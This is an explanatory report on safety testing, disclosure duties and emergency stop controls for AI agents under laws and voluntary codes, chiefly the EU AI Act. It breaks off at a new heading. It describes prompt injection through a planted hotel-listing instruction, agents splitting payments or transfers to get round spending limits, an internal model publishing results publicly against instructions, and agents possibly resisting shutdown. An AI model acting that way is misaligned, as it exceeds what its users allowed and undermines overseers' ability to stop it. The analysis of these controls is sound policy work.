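# Safety-test disclosure and emergency controls for AI agents: what laws and voluntary frameworks require

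## AI agents, safety testing and emergency controls: the basics

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using software tools, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent can pick a flight to Copenhagen, fill in the booking form and pay, whereas a chatbot can only describe the flights. Companies now sell agents for office work, programming and web browsing. Because these products spend money, send messages and change files, buyers and governments want to know what the maker found in safety tests and who can stop an agent when it goes wrong.

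Definitions of an agent vary, and the European Commission has stated that the term has no legal definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that independently take actions towards complex goals under limited human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies four criteria that are more useful for deciding which products count as agents. An agent makes consequential decisions without continuous user input. It breaks a broad objective into parts, which in practice means making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It can change something outside the conversation. It also handles vague instructions across a range of related tasks, so a booking script that always runs the same five steps does not qualify.

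### One booking, layer by layer

Suppose an employee types, "Get me to Copenhagen for Tuesday's meeting and back on Wednesday, under €600, on the company card." She is the user. Her employer, which bought the agent and switched it on for its staff, is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The travel-software company that built the product and put it on the market is the provider. It probably rents the AI model inside the product, called the underlying model, from a larger AI company rather than training its own.

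The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. In this case, the tools are a flight search, a web browser, the employee's calendar and the payment card.

The booking then runs as a loop. The scaffold sends the model the employee's request, the provider's instructions and a list of tools. The model returns text, which may include a structured request to search for Tuesday flights. The scaffold checks that request against the permissions, runs it if allowed, and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. The model never accesses the airline's website directly. If it requests a €900 fare, the outcome depends on whether the scaffold has a spending limit, requires the employee to confirm, or passes every request on.

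*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2026) represents an AI agent system as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness that executes the model's actions, and E is the environment of files, websites and accounts they act on. Each action can change the environment, and the model's next output starts from the resulting state.

Different companies can control different parts of an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent. The agents that businesses build with HubSpot's Breeze run on OpenAI's models, and the customer does much of the configuration. OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer may therefore each have tested only part of a Breeze agent.

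### Why a test of the model is not a test of the agent

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the travel case. Two models in a simulated bank were told not to transfer more than $1,000 or split a larger sum to get round the limit. In chat, without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rule. With the same prompts and a working transfer tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. In one example, the chat version declined to move $2,000, while the tool-using version sent $1,000 twice. The money was not real, and both models are old by 2026 standards. The second model, Mistral 7B, also broke the rule in up to 18% of its text answers in some categories, although the abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. The finding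 that tool access increased violations is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

Changing the scaffold can also change how often an agent fails a safety test. Bisconti and colleagues built 157 sequences of office requests, in which harmless edits typically come before a risky instruction, and counted a failure only when the agent left a file in an unsafe state. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 23.1% of the risky cases in the researchers' own minimal scaffold and 3.8% in the Codex scaffold. The lower rate may not mean the agent was safer, because it also rarely completed the harmless edits in the Codex scaffold. Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate rose from 20.5% to 24.4% when the researchers moved it from their scaffold to Claude Code.

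Evidence on the other side comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by about 0.8 percentage points each. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points, and the splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Some individual changes were much larger than these averages. On one set of questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These benchmarks score answers and involve no payments or file changes, so the results have little bearing on the bank experiment. Gringras concludes that each configuration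 needs its own test.

A scaffold therefore makes the model's score a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, although it does not reliably make the model less safe. The employer in the travel case cannot learn from the model company's published tests whether this agent, with this card, will stay within the €600 limit. The employer needs an agent-specific evaluation, which tests the whole agent with its tools and permissions. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documentation of the model alone risk "false assurance".

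### What agent safety testing covers

Developers often publish safety-test results in a system card, a report on a product's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a useful example because it covers standard tests of the model separately from the product's risks.

Misuse tests check whether an agent will carry out a harmful task its own user requests, such as booking a trip on a stolen card. ChatGPT Agent correctly refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, and 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts.

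Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads. For example, an attacker might add text to a hotel listing that instructs any agent opening the page to send the traveller's passport details elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests of the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant planted instructions 95% of the time but resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch sensitive data. OpenAI says these figures cover the model's behaviour alone, without the product's filters and monitors, so even an agent's own card can contain results that do not test the complete agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

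An AI agent can take unauthorised actions even when nobody is attacking it, such as buying the wrong fare or paying without asking. OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT Agent asked for confirmation when it should have. The agent asked in 91.0% of cases overall, which OpenAI believes is an underestimate, and in 100% of cases involving financial transactions.

The fourth kind of test, which covers long tasks, is the least mature. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that did things the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. In one case, OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it published them on a public GitHub page. Steps that look acceptable individually can also add up to an outcome that nobody would have approved. For example, an agent with a limit of €600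 per purchase could buy a €900 trip in two halves without exceeding its limit, and a test that scores each action separately would pass it.

### Who sees the results

A provider can share test results with the public, a regulator, an auditor or the business customer, and sharing them with one of these does not mean the others have seen them.

Publishing test results lets anyone check a provider's claims, but it can also help attackers. OpenAI left the details of successful injection attacks out of its system card to avoid showing others how to carry them out. A regulator can receive such details in confidence and act on them, but outsiders then cannot judge the quality of the tests. An auditor examines the evidence or reruns the tests and gives an opinion, whose reliability depends on how much access the auditor had. A business customer has the narrowest and perhaps most practical interest.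 It wants results for the configuration it is about to buy, and may get them under a confidentiality clause that bars it from sharing them with its own employees. If a duty to "disclose" names only a regulator, a provider can therefore satisfy it without publishing anything.

### Kinds of emergency control

An emergency control is any means of pausing, restricting or shutting down an agent that is causing harm or is about to. Controls differ mostly in how much they stop besides that agent. They are listed below from narrow to wide, but the order is rough because each control's reach depends on who uses it.

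| Control | What stops in the travel case | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing one run | This booking | The agent's other bookings; its logins stay valid |
| Revoking credentials | Anything that needs the company card or the airline login | Searching, writing, and work through other accounts |
| Disabling a tool | Payments in every run that uses the payment tool | Flight searches, calendar changes, email |
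| Cutting off a user | Every run under this employee's account | Her colleagues' runs |
| Halting the model's processing | All agents that depend on the halted model service | Orders already with the airline or the bank |
| Withdrawing the product | Sale and use of the agent for all customers | Other products on the same model |

A halt by the model company can affect more products than withdrawing one AI travel agent. Withdrawal comes last because it is meant to be long-term.

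Some of these controls work automatically. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent had a "watch mode" at launch that paused the run on sensitive sites, such as a bank account, when the user went inactive or left the conversation. For its long-running internal model, OpenAI first paused all access and later added a monitor that can pause a single session and alert the user. Pausing one session interrupts less work, so it is easier to justify on a mere suspicion. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent or retract the whole deployment, so an employer has to decide whether one bad booking justifies interrupting everybody's work.

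Confirmation prompts and similar features limit what an agent does in normal operation, but unlike emergency controls, they do not give anyone a way to stop an agent that has already gone wrong. For example, ChatGPT Agent pauses for approval before it completes a purchase, and OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode in which the agent starts tasks without being signed in to websites.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the employer pauses the run after the agent has paid for the outbound flight but before it has booked the return, the employee has only a one-way ticket. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a halted system does no further harm, including through half-finished actions. A complete emergency control needs to bring the agent to a safe state as well as stop it.

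### Autonomy levels L1 to L5

How much depends on these controls varies with the part that the user plays. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. Applied to the Copenhagen trip:

- **L1, operator.** The employee plans the trip and chooses the flights; the agent fills in forms on command.
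- **L2, collaborator.** She and the agent divide the work, and she can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and books, and consults her on preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.
- **L4, approver.** The agent turns to her only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password or a payment that needs her approval.
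- **L5, observer.** The agent does everything. She can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The level is a design choice, so a provider could ship the same model with the same tools at L2 or L5. A very capable agent can run at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action. One product can also span several levels. For example, Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4.

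Other scales exist, and they do not agree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Staufer and colleagues put Perplexity's Comet browser at L4 to L5. The scales probably disagree partly because some define autonomy by the AI's capability, while Feng's defines it by the user's role, which is the more useful measure for emergency controls. At L2, the employee will probably notice a €900 fare before the agent pays. At L4, she may approve it out of habit, a danger Feng and colleagues also raise, and at L5 someone else has to watch the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents in-house, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

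### Four legal conditions

Whether anyone must test an agent, disclose the results or keep a way to stop it depends on the status of the relevant rule. A rule in force binds companies today. A rule that is enacted but not yet applicable has become law but takes effect later. A proposed rule is a draft that may change or never be adopted. A voluntary rule binds, at most, the companies that sign up to it.

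A law can be in force before all of its duties apply, so each duty's start date has to be checked separately. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI systems (those that face its strictest product rules because of their intended use) start only on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. As of 4 December 2026, those duties are law, but no provider has to follow them yet.

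Whether the travel agent's provider must disclose its safety tests and keep a working stop depends partly on the status of the rule. A rule in force can require both now, an enacted rule that has not yet taken effect can require them from a certain date, a bill requires neither for now, and a voluntary code applies only if the provider has signed it. Someone who reads all four as current requirements will overestimate the employer's protections. Someone can also underestimate what is required by assuming that a voluntary code involves no legal obligations. The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it sets out how providers can meet obligations under the Act, so a company that declines to sign must still meet those obligations some other way.

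## What to ask of a rule before counting it as a requirement

A law on AI safety can be in force without requiring anyone to disclose tests of an agent or keep a way of stopping it. In the Copenhagen case, a testing duty might bind only the company that trained the model, and a duty to build a stop button might not specify who may press it. Checking what a law requires takes seven questions about disclosure and six about stopping the agent.

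### Disclosure

Here is an invented clause that looks like a disclosure duty: "Providers of AI models shall test their models for safety and make the results available to the authority on request." The table applies the seven questions to it.

| Question | Answer in the invented clause | Consequence for the travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | The model's provider | The travel-software company and the employer owe nothing |
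| Which layer must they test? | The model | Nobody has to test the agent with its browser and payment card |
| What must they report? | "The results" | A one-line pass mark might be enough |
| To whom? | The authority | The employer and the public may see nothing |
| When? | On request | An authority unaware of a problem has little reason to ask |
| Who verifies the report? | No answer | The provider's own account stands |
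| What happens on breach? | No answer | Ignoring the request may cost nothing |

A rule that doesn't bind the agent's maker or operator, or that covers only the model, isn't a disclosure requirement for that agent, however heavy the fines. A rule that meets both conditions but is weak on timing, verification or penalties still creates a duty, though a buyer can't rely on it much.

The hardest question with agents is whom a rule binds, because several companies build and run each agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that duties built on provider disclosure do not adequately address it. The EU AI Act also transfers the provider's duties to a company that relabels or substantially modifies a high-risk system, as Oren Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a preprint on how law halts dangerous machines. The company that trained the model may then owe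 the new provider only information and technical help.

A duty to report incidents to an authority is also different from a duty to show buyers, before the sale, how an agent performed in tests. California's and New York's frontier AI laws both require developers to report critical safety incidents, within fifteen days in California and, from January 2027, within seventy-two hours in New York. Both laws exempt these reports from public-records law.

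Verification matters because few outsiders can check a provider's claims. Perez points out that deployers cannot inspect a model and that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate one.

### Perez's four dimensions of a stop

The questions about stopping come from Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University. He argues that a stop is a legal and institutional practice as well as a device, so a law that merely requires a red button leaves most of the problem unsolved. He analyses every stop along four dimensions:

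- *Technical affordances* are the interruptions that are physically possible: what someone can halt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects.
- *Interruption authority* is the power to halt the system, together with the conditions on using it and the procedure for contesting it.
- *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies a halt.
- *Epistemic standing* concerns whose knowledge counts when people decide on a halt or dispute one.

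Triggers and standing are easy to confuse. In the travel case, a payment above €600 could be a trigger, while standing determines whether the employee's report of the payment is enough or only the provider's monitoring data counts.

Perez illustrates the dimensions with an episode from June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. The technical means of stopping existed, but who should hold the authority was contested, and the company and the government disagreed about whether the evidence justified a halt. Perez treats standing as the central issue, since each side claimed to know better whether the model was safe.

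The gaps he finds in existing law raise two more questions: what must be preserved when a system stops, and when it may resume. Aviation offers an example of how to answer the second. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. It lifted the order in November 2020, once a directive had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

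### From the escalator to the AI agent

The answers to these questions depend on the machine, and Perez distinguishes four paradigms. The simple one is the escalator, where anyone can see a rider in trouble, anyone may press the stop button, and pressing it usually helps. Even so, in February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later.

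Trained staff need to shut down a process plant, such as a refinery, in a set order. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power can cause the release that the operators want to prevent. The person who notices the danger may not have the authority to shut the plant down. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge gives the order.

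A railway stop is a networked stop because halting one train changes what is safe for the trains behind it. Passengers, drivers and controllers therefore share the authority to stop. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so, and when they saw no response they climbed out onto the track.

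Agentic AI combines these difficulties. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its interfaces to tools, the server that runs the scaffold, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies control them, and a halt at one can leave work running at another. Perez adds that a capable agent may act to prevent itself from being stopped, a problem that no earlier machine posed.

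The claim that agents will resist shutdown has the least support outside the laboratory. Perez concedes that the experiments use stylised dilemmas and that no real-world base rates exist, and his study of 1,213 AI incidents found only two cases of resistance. But companies already build and sell agents in ways that divide control over them, so his questions are useful even to someone who doubts that agents will resist shutdown.

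### A stop in the middle of a payment

When someone presses an escalator's stop button, the steps stop and everyone nearby can see it. Riders may stumble, but they can then walk off. Stopping an escalator is nearly the same as making it safe, so a law can require a "stop" without defining the word.

Suppose the travel agent is buying a €280 outbound flight. It deducts the fare from the trip budget in the employer's database, requests the card payment, waits for the airline's confirmation and then writes the ticket number into the database. An administrator presses "stop" after the agent requests the payment but before the confirmation arrives. The database now shows €280 spent and no ticket, and the bank may still complete the payment.

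The outcome depends on which part the button stops. If it stops the model, the scaffold may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If it kills running tools, partial work is lost, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns, and there may be no program left to record the confirmation when it arrives. Revoking the card prevents the agent from buying the return flight but does not refund the €280.

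Software makers use the word "stop" too loosely to capture these differences. Khan (2026) writes in *Stop Means Stop* that names such as "pause" and "cancel" imply that no action needing permission will take effect while a run is halted. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* defines a stop more strictly, requiring that no tool starts and no new request goes to the model afterward. Open approval requests also lapse, helper agents stop, and the model later receives only true information about what happened. Both definitions restrict further actions, but neither specifies what should happen to a payment already sent.

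Reversing a payment is harder than preventing it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, separates three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. It found that few systems support any rollback, and that support for undoing outside effects is the rarest.

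Restarting the agent from a saved copy could make matters worse. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that restoring an agent's checkpoint does not in general restore the payment systems, mailboxes and databases outside it. If the administrator restores the travel agent to the moment before the payment, the agent will have no record of having paid and could buy a second ticket. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller rollback, in which the system also runs a compensating action for each completed step, where one is available. There may be no such action for a non-refundable fare.

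Stopping an agent can set off new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent stops sending it a regular signal. Someone has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

A machine can still be dangerous after it stops. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, held partly by air brakes that depended on a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure a train after it has stopped.

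The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state" but, as Perez observes, does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. For the travel agent, a usable definition might require that no further payments go out, that someone finds out whether the pending payment went through, and that the database matches what they find. It might also require that a named person receives a list of what the agent finished and what it left undone.

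| Question | Escalator | Travel agent halted in mid-purchase |
|---|---|---|
| What can someone stop? | The whole machine, at once | The model, the scaffold, a tool or the card, but perhaps not the payment already sent |
| Who may or must stop it? | Anyone present may | The model company, the travel-software company and the employer each control a part, so the rule has to name one or more of them |
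| What evidence triggers the stop? | A rider visibly in trouble | A spending alert, or a pattern across purchases that look acceptable one by one |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | The employee's, the employer's or the provider's, depending on the rule |
| What must be preserved? | Usually little | The agent's logs, the payment reference and the state of the database |
| When may operation resume? | Once the rider is free and staff have checked the machine | Once someone has reconciled the payment with the database and fixed the cause |

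### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez applied his framework to forty laws, international texts, technical standards and company policies on AI. He found a binding stop requirement in seven, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation. The other four apply to a service, one customer's use of a system, or an operator's right to keep providing it.

| Instrument with a binding stop | What the stop reaches | Position on 4 December 2026 |
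|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A system in operation; also the market availability of systems and models | The built-in stop and the deployer's duty to suspend start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system in operation | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A system in operation; also its market availability | In force since 1 March 2026, but most older systems have until March 2027 to comply, and those in healthcare, education and finance until September 2027 |
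| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | An operator's provision of a system | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | A flow of content, or a service | In force since August 2023 |
| China, Measures on human-like interactive AI | A service | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee's use of a system | Operative since 2 August 2026 |

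Perez's count of seven depends on a generous test. He included any binding power to order the interruption of a system or service, and any binding duty to carry out an interruption or make one possible. South Korea's Framework Act on AI qualifies because an operator told to end a violation might have to stop providing its system, although Perez says the Act adds no power to stop a running system. California's law qualifies even though it is triggered by the removal of a label that identifies AI-generated content.

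The count is otherwise strict. Perez left out duties to report, assess or disclose, and general enforcement remedies such as suspending a business licence. He also left out measures that cut off a single user while the service continues for everyone else. Cutting off one account might be exactly what the employer in the travel case needs, so anyone checking a particular agent should also look for provisions that require this.

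The total of forty also depends on how statutes are grouped. Perez counted thirteen US state statutes on companion chatbots separately, and none of them contains a stop requirement. Counting them as one entry, as his own table does, reduces the total to 28 and raises the share of instruments with a binding stop requirement from under a fifth to a quarter. The other instruments without a binding stop requirement include standards and company frameworks that mention halting but have no legal force. Perez does not claim to cover every jurisdiction, and he used unofficial translations of the Chinese and Vietnamese laws.

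For anyone checking an agent now, the start dates matter more than the total. Perez counts two EU provisions as covering systems in operation, but both are duties for high-risk systems and do not apply yet. In his survey, only South Korea and Vietnam already have a binding rule on stopping a running system in effect, and many older systems in Vietnam still have time to comply.

None of the forty instruments fully specifies how companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when operation may resume. China's 2026 Measures partly cover preservation by requiring a provider that stops its service because of a major security threat to keep the relevant records.

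A country with no entry among the seven may still have the power to stop an AI product. Perez excluded laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate an older activity into which AI has since been built. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two models was an export-control measure, so it is also outside his count.

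## Finding the duties in European Union law

The employer in the Copenhagen case would like to rely on the EU AI Act's duties to test a system and document the results, and to build in a way to stop it. These duties don't protect the employer today because they don't apply before December 2027. Even then, they will cover only high-risk systems, which a travel-booking agent normally is not. The duties already in force fall mostly on the company that trained the underlying model.

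### Classifying the agent

Almost any agent meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission holds, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that agents are not a separate category because the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and add that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system. According to the law firm Bristows, an agent that delegates to helper agents may be one system or several, depending partly on whether anyone sells the helpers separately. The number of systems affects how many conformity assessments (checks, before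 sale, that a product meets the legal requirements) the provider must complete.

Whether the agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk, but not one that answers customers and issues refunds, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. A coding agent is ordinarily not high-risk, and neither is the travel agent, even if it could misuse the company card.

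A provider can also decide for itself that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider records its reasoning and registers the system in a public EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the public entry. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

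A customer can also bring an agent into the high-risk category by changing its use. If an employer uses an office agent to rank job applicants, and its maker never intended it for recruitment, Article 25 makes the employer the provider, with all the provider's duties.

The underlying model needs a separate check. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation. The company that provides a model with systemic risk has extra duties, whether or not any agent built on the model is high-risk.

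### Which duties apply on 4 December 2026

In EU law, a duty is "applicable" when a regulator can enforce it, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the parts that matter most for agents: the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, the technical requirements (including testing, documentation and the stop control) and the duties of providers and deployers. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

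Many older systems will be exempt even then. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. An AI recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without the stop mechanism that the Act otherwise requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

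It is hard to say how long the exemption would last for an agent. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider's assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers of agents often swap the underlying model or add tools, which might qualify. Bristows warns that an agent can also drift by finding new ways to use its tools or accumulating memory across sessions. It adds that without a replayable history of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, nobody may be able to tell whether the agent has changed enough to qualify.

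Three sets of duties apply already:

- Providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models since August 2025, and those whose models carry systemic risk have had to evaluate them and reduce the risks. Models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.
- Providers and deployers must respect the list of prohibited practices. The Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people as relevant to agents.
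- Transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to start marking it as artificial.

### Who sees the test results

Suppose the travel-software company also sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and that the high-risk duties already apply. The company must test the agent before selling it, against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation covering the test procedures, the data, the metrics, the test logs and the signed test reports. Annex IV also requires the company to describe how it used or modified other companies' components, such as the underlying model. Because these duties apply to the system, they come close to requiring an evaluation of the specific agent.

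Only authorities and any outside body that assesses the product have a right to see that file. Article 13 entitles the employer to the instructions for use, but not to the test reports. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and describe the human oversight measures.

For most Annex III uses, the provider must upload the electronic instructions for use to the EU database that Article 71 sets up, so anyone will be able to read the stated performance levels. The main exceptions are law enforcement and migration, where the public entry omits the instructions, and critical infrastructure, which providers register nationally. Products that are high-risk under Annex I do not go into the database.

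Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. It does not cover test results. If the travel agent chats with a hotel receptionist about a late arrival, she should learn that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious, but she has no right to learn how often it makes mistakes. Bristows notes that agents make the duty to inform people harder to meet, because their emails and posts reach people who never chose to deal with an AI system.

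| Document | What it covers about tests | Layer | Who sees it | Applicable on 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Procedures, metrics, logs and signed reports | The agent | Authorities and any outside assessor | No |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The agent | The deployer | No |
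| Database entry (Articles 49 and 71) | The instructions for use, in most cases | The agent | The public | Not in practice, since nothing is yet classed as high-risk |
| Transparency notice (Article 50) | Nothing | None | People who deal with the agent | Yes |
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Testing process and evaluation results | The model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
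| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Capabilities and limitations | The model | Those companies | Yes |

In the last row, the travel-software company has a right to information that gives it a good understanding of the model, but the Act's minimum list for that information does not mention safety-test results. A provider of a high-risk agent will be in a stronger position because its component suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaking that duty.

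Verification before sale is weak because, for most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. An authority can inspect the file afterwards. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to giving the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies, a Model Report for each such model by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, its evaluations, the remaining risks and the safeguards, and explains why the company thinks it can go ahead.

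The AI Office sees the report itself. Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A missing summary therefore does not prove that a company has broken its commitment. A published summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

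The Code also comes closer than any other applicable EU rule to calling for models to be tested as agents. Under its appendix on evaluations, signatories should match the expected context of use, for instance by giving the model equivalent scaffolding and tools. The Commission lists this among the passages that deal with agentic use, along with one suggesting safeguards for groups of interacting agents. This is still not an agent-specific evaluation, because the model company tests for large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, in scaffolds it expects to be typical.

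The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company which follows a text complies with the law. Companies may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Meta has no code to rely on but is still bound by the Act.

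### The stop button and the person who may press it

The Act has two kinds of rules on stopping agents. Stop duties require a company to stop an agent or remain able to stop it, and stop powers allow a public authority to order a stop.

The best-known stop duty is in Article 14(4)(e), which requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee it intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to every measure listed in that paragraph. An on-screen button is one of several lawful ways to comply. The provider can build the measure into the system where technically feasible, specify a measure for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

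Under Article 26, the deployer chooses the people who oversee the system and must give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the recruitment example, the employer might appoint two members of its personnel department. Neither a public authority nor the applicant whose CV the agent has misread can press the stop button. The Act does not assign human oversight to officials or give them control of the provider's or deployer's stop, so an authority that wants the agent halted has to order a company to do it.

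Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to think that using it according to the instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the authority. An agent that rejects women at twice the rate of equally qualified men would meet that test, but one that merely wastes money probably would not. The duty covers only risks that arise when the system is used according to the instructions. For a serious incident, the same paragraph requires the deployer to notify the provider and the authorities at once, but doesn't expressly require suspension.

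Article 20 puts a matching duty on the provider. A provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. For a hosted agent, this may have a wider effect than one customer stopping its own use, since the provider can switch off every customer's copy.

The Act does not define "safe state", so a lawful stop may still leave harm uncorrected. Suppose an overseer halts the recruitment agent after it has sent 40 of 100 rejection emails based on a wrong criterion. The agent has stopped, but 40 people believe they did not get the job and 60 have heard nothing. Perez complains that the text also leaves open how to handle a system that evades its stop and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers to keep the agent's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least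 six months. Those logs would at least show which 40 people need a correction.

### What a public authority can order

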